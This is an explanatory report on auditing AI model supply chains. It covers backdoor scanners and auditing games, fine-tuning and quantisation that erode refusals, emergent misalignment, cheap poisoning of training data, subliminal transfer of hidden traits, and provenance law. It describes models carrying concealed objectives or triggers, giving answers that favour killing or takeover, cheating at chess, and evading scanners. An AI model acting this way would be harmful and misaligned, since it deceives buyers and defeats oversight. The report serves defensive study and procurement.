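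### Auditors who search for hidden behaviour

Some researchers have tested human auditors as well as scanners, because people can combine methods and follow up odd results. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, failed. The aim affected the model's behaviour broadly and without a trigger, so it was probably easier to find than a backdoor. Anthropic also knew that there was something to find, which an ordinary buyer wouldn't know.

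Qin, Hua and colleagues used methods that start from a known bad behaviour and search for what triggers it, such as the year being 2028. The methods recovered the triggers of simple, artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Most buyers would have an even harder task, because they don't know what behaviour to look for.

The trading firm Jane Street has run a public contest on a much larger scale. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by the entrant zxsimon, the organisers planted backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights. Entrants received all the weights and could inspect the models' internal activity. zxsimon's team first had an automated assistant send the models a wide range of prompts, which was one of the approaches that didn't work. Such contests are valuable because the people searching for the backdoors didn't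 make them. But DeepSeek had published the original model, so entrants had a clean copy for comparison, which a buyer of a new base model wouldn't have.

Some monitors try to detect a backdoor when it activates instead of searching for its trigger. In experiments on sleeper-agent models, simple classifiers used a model's internal activity to predict when it was about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen triggered prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cautions that the same signal may not appear in other kinds of model, or in a backdoor trained to avoid it.

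### What a clean scan is worth

The value of a clean result depends on who might have planted the backdoor. Suppose the email firm thinks there is a 1% chance that the adapter has one. If Microsoft's scanner finds 87% of backdoors, as it did in its developers' tests, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.13%. If it finds half, as it did with Sun and colleagues' trigger models, the chance falls to 0.5%. If the backdoor is of a kind the scanner can't detect, the chance stays at 1%.

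An amateur who copied a published method might well leave the traces the scanner looks for, but a capable attacker can download the same scanner and check the model before releasing it. A buyer with something valuable to protect should worry mostly about capable attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to its exact trigger, which would remove one of the scanner's advantages. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

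Scanning is still worthwhile because it takes little effort compared with the harm a backdoor could do, and it forces attackers to work harder. But a scan that finds nothing isn't enough reason to use a component from an unknown source where a hidden trigger would be disastrous.

### When the maker is the attacker

A signature protects the firm against an outsider who alters the file, but not against a maker who plants a backdoor, because all the signatures will be genuine. In that case, provenance records help mainly because they can be used to identify who is responsible, which deters an established company more than a stranger who can open another account.

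Provenance is more promising against an insider. Suppose a developer requires two people to approve every dataset and training run, and keeps a log that neither can alter. A dishonest engineer would then need an accomplice or a way around the system, and investigators could later see who approved what. These controls make a backdoor less likely to be planted, but they don't make an existing one easier to detect in the weights.

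Even complete records can fail to reveal a backdoor. In the white-box constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), the attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the program starts from. An auditor would find nothing wrong with the code or the data. Repeating the run exactly would produce identical weights, because it would start from the same tampered numbers. Publishing those numbers wouldn't help either, since no efficient test can distinguish them from untampered ones.

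The researchers suggest three remedies: the customer supplies the random numbers, the supplier proves that it drew them fairly, or several independent parties generate them together. Any of these could work when the supplier only provides computing power for a standard training program. They are much less adequate when the customer also relies on the supplier's expertise to choose the program and the data, as people who download models usually do.

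Semgrep, which sells software security tools, argues that the industry needs independent auditors because buyers can't reverse engineer model weights as they can ordinary programs. It cites Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, which described a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable software) that inserted a backdoor into software it built. The compiler's own source code looked clean because an earlier compromised version had passed the backdoor on. Semgrep adds that developers can train models to pass benchmarks, so scores can't replace an audit.

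Semgrep has a commercial interest in more checking, but the argument is sound if auditors get more access than the buyer. An auditor with only the finished weights has to use the same scanners as everyone else, while one who can also examine the training data, the filters and each stage of training has evidence that a supplier would rarely show to every customer. Anthropic's auditing game gives this some support, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill.

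The timing of the audit also matters, because an auditor who arrives after training can read the records but can't choose the random numbers. Similarly, a nuclear inspector can't examine a weld that the manufacturer has already covered.

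## What changes when a model is fine-tuned or given an adapter?

Even an auditor who watches every stage of a base model's training can vouch only for the weights that training produced. Many buyers run different weights, because they or their suppliers have fine-tuned the model, attached an adapter, or compressed it to fit a cheaper machine.

### How a small file changes a large model

A low-rank adapter adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, to a table of weights W. The full formula also scales that product:

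W + (α/r)BA

The *rank*, r, is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α is a setting that scales the change up or down. If B is the column (1, 2) and A is the row (0.1, 0.3), their product BA is a table with the rows (0.1, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.6). In this small example, B and A together hold four numbers, as many as W has weights. In a large table with 16.8 million weights, a rank-8 adapter can change every weight using only 65,536 numbers.

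The adapter's maker can't choose those 16.8 million changes freely, because every row of BA must be a weighted sum of A's eight rows. This restriction seems to do little harm to performance. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports that its adapters matched or beat full fine-tuning on several models, including GPT-3, with up to 10,000 times fewer trained parameters.

The size of an adapter file is a poor guide to how much it changes the model. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) measured the total change that public adapters make to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. A 13-megabyte maths adapter scored 16.6, while a 105-megabyte coding adapter scored 1.7. Another coding adapter, at 160 megabytes, scored only 0.02, meaning it left the base model practically unchanged. A buyer who tested that adapter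 on programming tasks might have credited it with the base model's skill.

The value of α is normally stored in a separate configuration file. Doubling it doubles the adapter's effect without changing B or A, so a signature that covers only the adapter's weights would remain valid. Users can also add BA to W permanently, so that the adapted model runs no slower than the original. But this produces new full-size weights, whose hash matches neither the base model's nor the adapter's. If the email firm keeps the two files separate, it can at least still check that the base is the one it tested.

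### Harmless training can weaken refusals

A chat model trained to refuse harmful requests may refuse fewer of them after fine-tuning, even on harmless data. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, gave them 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the answers. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo follow nearly any harmful instruction. Ordinary datasets of instructions and answers, not designed to do harm, also weakened refusals, though by less.

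Fine-tuning normally rewards a model only for matching its examples. If every example shows an assistant doing as the user asked, nothing in the training penalises the model if it stops refusing requests. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its earlier safety training, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with it.

The size of the loss is hard to predict. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) trained adapters on harmless data for four open models and measured the average share of harmful requests each model refused across seven benchmarks. The table gives the change in percentage points.

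| Base model | Refusals before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases. Training on code made almost no difference to the Qwen model but left the smaller Llama refusing only 13.6% of harmful requests, so a buyer can't tell from the subject of the training data how far refusals will fall. Each figure comes from a single run, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup can produce surprisingly different safety results. Results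 also differ between benchmarks. The medical version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the requests in one and 22.1% in another.

General benchmarks can also miss the failure that matters most for a particular job. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions to assist with credit risk. Its decision-quality score rose from 0.341 to 0.524, and its refusals of generally harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts designed to elicit unfair lending, the share of answers that cited a protected characteristic such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. These percentages would fit a test of only 24 prompts, with a rise from 16 to 23, but the increase is large enough to take seriously. The original model was already bad at this, so a buyer who assumed it was safe would have been wrong even before the fine-tuning.

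Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found no significant overall change. Seven of the medical models, including the UltraMedical models, broke safety rules less often, while others, such as Meditron3, broke them more often. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that a medical fine-tune of Qwen3-8B did worse than its base on every safety-relevant measure, and that its scores on ordinary cases did not reveal the problem. Both results can hold if the outcome depends on the model and the training recipe, as the table suggests.

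The email firm could tolerate a model that no longer refuses requests as long as the firm's software accepts only five queue names, but not if the model also drafted replies.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code that contained security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. A version trained on secure code did not behave this way. The researchers called the effect *emergent misalignment*, meaning that training on a narrow task had produced harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects. The work later appeared in *Nature*, according to a commentary by 丁 (2026), *人工智能学会“使坏”，我们怎么办？*.

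The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The lower figure is the better estimate of how widespread the behaviour was, but 6% would still be alarming in a product bought to write code.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained an adapter for each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and a second adapter on secure code for comparison. They had the models complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. One model wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described confronting the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

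GPT-4o again became misaligned. Each of the 12 open models was trained twice with different random seeds. Two became misaligned in both runs, and three more did in one run. The two that became misaligned both times had more than 200 billion weights each, so a supplier that checks its training data on a small model may miss an effect that appears in the large one.

Misalignment usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. The maker of a fine-tune can use this finding, but a buyer who downloads the finished weights can't go back to an earlier checkpoint unless the maker saved one and shares it.

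The results were worse when Schreiber and Goldstein trained the models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, and early stopping could not prevent this without sacrificing much of the task. This is partly unsurprising, because many test sentences concerned safety and harm, which is close to what the training data taught. Seven of the 12 also became less truthful, which is better evidence that the effect spread beyond the training subject.

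A tiny change to a model can cause emergent misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) produced it in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model with a single rank-1 adapter, trained on risky financial advice with a scaling factor α of 256. They saw no strong sign of it on StrongREJECT, a standard test that uses harmful requests, because the model mainly gave harmful answers to harmless questions. A buyer who checks only whether a fine-tune still refuses harmful requests could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

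Rao and colleagues also found that a quick repair can look more durable than it is. Training on only 40 examples of good advice seemed to restore the model, which then resisted a second attempt to misalign it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the restored model again. If a supplier says that a short round of retraining fixed its model, the buyer should ask how the supplier tested the fix.

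Even in an affected model, some questions draw far more harmful answers than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that the original model's internal activity on a question could partly predict how the fine-tune would score on it. This might eventually help testers choose their questions, if they have the original model.

### Safe parts can make an unsafe whole

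A company that offers ten adapters for each of five base models, at three levels of precision, has 150 products. If customers can use two adapters at once, each base has 45 possible pairs, which adds another 675 products across the five bases and three precision levels. Testing each of the five bases and 50 adapters once would not cover these combinations, because several changes together can have an effect that none of them has alone.

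Suppose a model refuses a request whenever an internal score is above zero, and the base model's score for a particular request is 1.0. Two adapters each lower the score by 0.6. With either adapter alone, the score is 0.4 and the model still refuses, but with both, the score is −0.2 and the model complies. Real networks are harder to predict because a change in one layer also alters the inputs to every later layer.

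Aharon and colleagues combined four public adapters, for maths, code, general language and medicine, after checking that each was made for the right base model. None of them alone lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by more than about five points. Adding all four at full strength lowered that score from 70.7% to 60.3%, and the score on a set of programming tasks from 62.8% to 44.5%. At half strength, the maths score was 70.5%, but the programming score was still only 56.1%. The model's performance therefore varied noticeably with the strength setting, even though the components were the same.

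The researchers then added a fifth adapter. Its public page described it as suitable for Llama 3.1, but its configuration file listed Llama 3 as the base. In a rerun, the original four scored 61.5% on GSM8K, and adding the fifth reduced the score to 38.1%. A check of the adapter's behaviour on ten short prompts had shown nothing unusual, but reading the declared base was enough to reject it. The wrong base may not fully explain the drop, because this adapter also made a change of 46 on the researchers' scale, nearly three times the largest change made by any of the other four. Running it on Llama 3 would help separate the two causes.

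Such mismatches are easy to come across. Aharon and colleagues randomly sampled 80 adapters that appeared in searches for two base models. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 named a different base model. This shows how easily a buyer who relies on search can pick the wrong adapter. It doesn't measure how many adapters are defective, since most of the 41 may work well on the model they were made for.

Merging whole models can also undo safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes blending models trained to follow instructions with the raw models they came from, in proportions from 10% to 90%. As the raw model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic language fell to roughly the raw model's level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed almost flat. The paper reasonably argues that this adds no new public risk, because anyone can already download the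 raw model, but that doesn't help a buyer who chose the instruction-trained version for its safer behaviour.

Quantisation can have a similar effect without any new training. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 45 compressed versions of six small models. In nine of them, the quality of ordinary answers held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest fall was in a Llama model with a billion weights, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points. A buyer who tested safety only if quality had dropped would have approved all nine.

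Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular methods of storing weights at 4 bits. According to the model that graded the answers, a common 4-bit GGUF format never changed the refusal rate by more than three points. The label "4-bit" therefore doesn't identify precisely enough what a buyer has tested. Kadadekar's largest models had about 7 billion weights, and the results may not carry over to much larger ones. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) calls the wider evidence on compressing finished models inconclusive, and cites one study in which moderate compression may have made models harder to jailbreak.

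### Testing a fine-tune against its base

The buyer should first require the supplier to identify the exact base model, ideally by hash. A name such as "Llama 3" can refer to several releases, and Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a quantised copy often keeps the original's name even though it computes different numbers. This step relies entirely on provenance evidence. If the supplier can't provide it, a lineage test may suggest a likely parent, but such tests are better at identifying a model's family than at telling two close releases apart.

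With the right base in hand, the buyer can run it and the fine-tune on the same tests. A refusal rate of 80% means little alone, since it could be an improvement or a serious loss. Using the same prompts for both also makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose the base refuses 180 of 200 harmful requests and the fine-tune refuses 160, having lost 24 refusals and gained 4. If the two models were equally likely to be the one that refused, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 4 would arise about once in 6,000 tries by the usual approximation:

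z = (24 − 4) / √(24 + 4) ≈ 3.8

If each model had a separate set of 200 prompts, the same two totals would give a z of only 2.8, which would occur by chance about once in 200 tries.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base is a performance test, but it first requires provenance evidence that identifies the base. Customers of Composer 2 could not have made this comparison before they knew that the model came from Kimi K2.5. The company that does the fine-tuning is usually best placed to run the comparison because it has both versions. It may also have legal duties as the new model's provider.

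A buyer can test an adapter beyond its target task without knowing where it came from. The experiments above suggest including harmful requests, harmless questions that might draw harmful answers, and factual questions. The buyer should also add cases specific to the job, as the lending example shows, and use more than one benchmark. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that the choice of benchmark, and of the evaluator grading the answers, can change the conclusion about the effects of fine-tuning. Knowing the training data helps the buyer decide what to test. For example, a model trained on insecure code should be tested for deception, where Schreiber and Goldstein measured GPT-4o's largest change.

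Finally, the buyer should retest the assembled system with the base, adapter, precision, prompt template and filters that it will use. It can run these tests without records, but it needs records to be sure later that the system in service is the one it tested. Cesarano and Monperrus propose the equivalent of a software *lockfile*, a list that fixes the exact version of every part and records which adapter belongs with which base. The email firm could keep such a list, with a hash for each file, and repeat its tests whenever an entry changes. It would have to test only the product it runs, not all 150 in a supplier's catalogue.

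The same applies after a repair. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a safety patch that developers extract once from a base model and attach to its fine-tunes without further training. The patch is meant only for models that share that base, so anyone using it first needs to know the model's lineage. Seth and colleagues repaired their lending model until it refused 97.5% of harmful requests, more than the original did, but 83.3% of its answers to the lending prompts still cited a protected characteristic. Another repair method they tried reduced a model's score on school maths problems to zero.

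## Can a dataset be judged by its contents alone?

Many of the failures that appear after fine-tuning start in the training data, so developers would like to catch them there. A dataset looks easier to judge than a set of weights because people can read its examples. Inspection does catch many problems, but it works less well on those that don't show up in individual examples.

### What an inspector can find

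Software finds exact duplicates by hashing every example and looking for repeated hashes, and near-duplicates by looking for long runs of shared words. Simple patterns catch most phone numbers and email addresses, but a phrase like "the only dentist in the village" can identify someone without matching any pattern. To find illegal images, investigators compare hashes with child-protection organisations' lists of known material. Stanford's search of LAION-5B relied partly on this method, which can't detect an image that nobody has reported.

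Inspectors can also catch crude *poisoning*, in which somebody adds or alters training examples to change how a model behaves. Suppose the stranger's 200 doctored emails all contain the trigger phrase and are all labeled "everything else". If a fifth of ordinary emails have that label, we would expect only about 40 of the 200 to have it. A program that ranks phrases by how strongly they are tied to one label would put the trigger near the top. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that counting unusual words, or having a language model review the examples, stopped standard poisoning attacks.

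### 250 documents

An inspector who can't examine a whole dataset has to rely on samples, which may miss a small amount of poisoned data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports the largest test so far of how little poisoned data is enough to compromise a model. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data.

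The planted behaviour was harmless. The model would write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured the effect by *perplexity*, which is high when text is improbable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough.

The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not weaken the poison's effect. For a 13-billion-weight model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned a Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

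The largest training set held about 260 million documents, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens each. Someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one poisoned document, and would have to read about three million for a 95% chance. In the email dataset, where 200 of the 60,200 emails are doctored, reading 900 at random gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one, but the reader might mistake it for an ordinary labelling error.

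The poisoned documents in the study would have been easy to filter out because they contained long runs of random text. According to Anthropic's summary, it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

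Anthropic argues that defenders have an advantage because the attacker must choose the poison before defenders inspect the data. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into a training set, and that writing enough of them is comparatively easy.

### Data that changes after inspection

Outsiders could insert material into some datasets cheaply. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage publishers from distributing the images themselves. Each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years after the publisher compiled the list. By then some website owners have let their domain names lapse, and anyone who buys one of those names can choose what later users download from it.

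Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 40,000) or COYO-700M for a year. Inspecting every image on the day of release would not have revealed which ones the buyer replaced later.

The researchers bought several lapsed domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests without supplying any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a simulation on their own computers, replacing 1,000 images in LAION-400M (0.00025% of the total) made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. They looked for signs that anyone had carried out such an attack and found none.

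Publishers can solve this problem by listing a hash for every image, so that the user's software can discard any image that has changed. This makes the dataset smaller. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded a collection of 3.3 million images again after five years, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Website owners had probably resized or re-encoded most of the changed images that were still online. A looser kind of hash tolerates such changes, but an attacker can design an image to fool it.

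Hashes don't help if bad material enters the dataset before the publisher calculates them. Wikipedia's editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but many training sets use periodic snapshots of the site, which copied articles in a predictable order. An attacker could edit an article shortly before it was copied, and the snapshot would keep the edit even if editors later undid it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could have affected 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, ignoring defences such as banning accounts. They suggested holding each snapshot for a day and applying any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime, which would catch about 90% of bad edits.

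A later version of the paper reports that six of the datasets had added image hashes and that the most popular download tool could now check them. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had none. Publishing hashes doesn't ensure that anybody uses them. Two older collections of faces already had hashes when Carlini and colleagues studied them, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each collection checked the hashes.

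### Traits hidden in numbers

A dataset may carry a trait that no reader can see, even if the data has not changed since its release and an inspector has read all of it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. Their paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, according to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*.

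1. The researchers instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls.
2. They had the teacher continue sequences of three-digit numbers, such as 192, 437, 362.
3. A filter discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining sequences. The student never saw the instruction about owls.
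5. They asked the student for its favourite animal.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student model chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Teacher models that gave malicious answers also passed on that tendency through numbers, even after the researchers had removed those with bad associations, such as 666.

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Scientific American that the filter might have missed meaningful references to the trait. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at identifying the trait they came from. The strongest evidence against Hickok's explanation is that the effect depended on the student's starting weights. An owl preference passed between models with the same base, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. If the numbers contained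 a readable hint about owls, an unrelated model should have been able to pick it up too.

### Why the starting weights matter

A toy model with two weights shows how this can happen. Both weights start at 1, and the numbers the model writes depend on their sum. Training the teacher to prefer owls changes its weights to 1.2 and 1.1, which raises the sum from 2 to 2.3. A student whose weights also start at 1 and that learns to match the teacher's sum will move each weight up by 0.15, to 1.15. Although the student was trained only on numbers, its weights are now much closer to the teacher's. If the preference for owls depends mainly on the first weight, the student has acquired most of it.

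A student with starting weights of 3 and −1 also has a sum of 2. Matching the teacher changes its weights to 3.15 and −0.85, which doesn't bring them meaningfully closer to the teacher's. In an unrelated model, the first weight would probably have a different function anyway.

The general argument is similar. Let Δ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the shared starting point, and let J describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. If the student reduces its squared error by small steps, its first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

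Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

which can't be negative. Whatever the training examples are about, the first step therefore can't take the student away from the teacher's change, and normally takes it part of the way along.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the original proof guarantees this only near the starting point, while real training takes many steps. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tracked the whole of training in a small network that reads handwritten digits. Using only random noise as input, they trained student networks to copy three spare outputs of the teacher that had no assigned meaning. The students could then identify 55% of digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers removed the part of each training step that also improved digit reading, accuracy fell to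 chance. This supports the theory, though a small digit reader is very different from a language model.

### When the effect appears

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, June 2026) argued that the effect arises only when developers train low-rank adapters. The effect was weak at very low and very high ranks, and disappeared when Nief's team trained all the weights. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, November 2026) disputed this. Nief's team had used one learning rate (the size of each training step) for every adapter rank. When Feng's team tuned the rate separately for each rank, the smallest adapters picked up the trait most strongly.

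After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats, Feng's student named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time when all its weights were trained, and 87% of the time when only a rank-1 adapter was trained. With 500,000 sequences, the student with all its weights trained also acquired a strong preference for cats. The effect is therefore not limited to adapters, but a buyer who trains an adapter on a modest dataset has more reason to worry than one who retrains the whole model on it.

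These results are a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify a dataset from its contents. The same 25,800 sequences were nearly harmless in one training run and potent in another, so whether a dataset is harmless depends partly on what the buyer does with it. Feng and colleagues recommend that audits of model-generated data consider how people will use it.

Testing the student model can also miss the trait. Nief and colleagues used a standard *system prompt* (instructions that come before the user's message) while training a student on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. The student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers when tested with the same system prompt, but in only 13% when tested without one.

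The effect also occurs in ordinary prose. Gisler and colleagues had a dolphin-loving model paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects, and used a second model to reject any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Training a student model on the remaining paraphrases raised its preference for dolphins by 19 percentage points. When the original sentences insulted dolphins, the preference still rose by 18 points. Only two of the five animals they tried showed a strong effect.

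*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports the transfer of a behaviour more troubling than a liking for dolphins. The teacher model answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on the teacher's number sequences, the student model answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's. Neither the trigger nor the effect of this backdoor appears in the data. However, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which a downloaded text dataset would not normally include. A version that used only the text needed 4.5 million sequences.

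Using an unrelated model is not a complete defence either. Draganov and colleagues studied a poisoning method that worked across model families, and none of the 11 data-level defences they tried consistently stopped it. Its success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, rather than the number, as with Souly's backdoors. A buyer could therefore weaken this kind of poison by mixing in clean data. Feng and colleagues cite later work that found faint traces of the preference in the text, which may explain how unrelated models could learn it.

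### Why the generating model belongs in the record

Suppose the stranger's 60,000 emails were written by a fine-tuned version of the firm's own base model rather than by customers. They might read well, have accurate labels and contain no personal data. But if that fine-tune had a hidden bias against some group of customers, an adapter trained on the emails could inherit it. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) found that neutral-looking text can carry targeted social biases, and that one screening method detected them only partly. Even a valid proof that the adapter was trained on these emails would not reveal the bias.

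If the record names the generating model, the firm can train a model from a different family, which removes the shared starting point. It can also test the generator directly, as Gisler and colleagues suggest. A trait is usually easier to see in the generator than in a student trained on its output. In another of Dubiński's experiments, a teacher tried to cheat in every game of chess, students trained on numbers it generated tried in 58% of games, and the original model tried in 11%.

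The generator's name is less useful if nobody knows which model it was built from. A developer who used Cursor's Composer 2 to write training data for a Kimi model in March 2026 would not have known that the two models were related. The record should therefore include the generator's base model and exact version as well as its product name.

Technical methods may eventually reduce the need for such records. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the signal, but shuffling the words of an email would make it unusable. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) recovered hidden animal preferences from the changes in students' weights without knowing in advance what to look for. Their method identifies what stays constant across different datasets from the same teacher,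 so the user has to know which datasets share a teacher.

### Who checks the records?

Dataset records are often missing or wrong even about licences, which are among the easier facts to record because the creator usually states them somewhere in public. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) audited 44 collections containing 1,858 fine-tuning datasets, with legal and AI experts helping to trace their sources and licences. It found that, on popular hosting sites, more than 70% of licences were missing and error rates exceeded 50%. There is little reason to expect better records of which model wrote the examples.

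The same group published a larger audit in December 2024, covering nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the content they drew on had restrictions on commercial use. Those restrictions had disappeared from the records as people built one dataset from another. Records linking models to datasets are also weak, since most of the bills of materials in Erfan's study of model pages listed no dataset.

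Better forms have existed for years. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed *datasheets for datasets*, which ask why and how people collected the data. They named them after the sheets that come with electronic components. A buyer can check the voltage on a component's datasheet by measuring it, but no measurement will show how somebody collected 60,000 emails. Hubs ask uploaders for a shorter description called a dataset card. Croissant, a format that the industry group MLCommons released in 2024, lets software read such descriptions.

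| Record | Who supplies the entries | What anyone verifies |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | The dataset's creator | Usually nothing |
| Dataset card on a hub | The uploader | Usually nothing beyond the format of some tags |
| Croissant file | The creator, or a hub's software | The format, and the files' hashes if the user checks them |
| Data Provenance Card | The Initiative's software, using its annotators' findings | Annotators trace the sources and licence |
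| Signed attestation | Whoever signs it | Who signed, and that the dataset has not changed since |

Only the Data Provenance Card involves an outsider who checks where the data came from, and that check is slow because much of it is manual. A more detailed datasheet won't help if only its author ever checks it against the facts. Annotators can often correct a wrong licence by reading the creator's web page, but if the creator never recorded which model generated the examples, there may be nowhere to look it up.

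## What do laws and large buyers require?

A dataset's creator has little reason to record which model generated the examples unless a law or an important customer requires it. Regulators now require some records of this kind, but they rarely specify how well a component must perform. The table covers the main European and American rules, and the recommendations that two US House committee chairs published in November 2026.

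| Rule | Provenance evidence | Performance evidence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Training process, data sources, licence | Evaluation results, kept for regulators | In force, enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Information from component suppliers | Tests against thresholds the provider sets | Most duties start in December 2027 |
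| EU Cyber Resilience Act | List of components, care in choosing them | Security tests where appropriate | Reporting duties in force, the rest start in December 2027 |
| US federal software attestation | Supplier's statement about how it develops software | None | Each agency decides |
| House chairs' recommendations | Country of origin, AI bill of materials | Systematic evaluation of Chinese models | Not law |

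### Europe's AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that contain them. Article 53 covers *general-purpose* models, which can do many kinds of tasks and include most large language models. A company that puts one on the European market must write two sets of documents. One is for regulators who ask for it, and covers training, testing and evaluation results. The other is for companies that build the model into their own systems, and must help them understand what the model can and can't do. Its minimum contents include the architecture, the licence, and the type and provenance of the training data, but not test results, so a buyer may have to ask for those or run its own tests.

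The company must also publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's template for this summary has a section where the company names the general-purpose models that generated its synthetic data. This would help a buyer worried about hidden traits, as long as the company knows what those models were built from.

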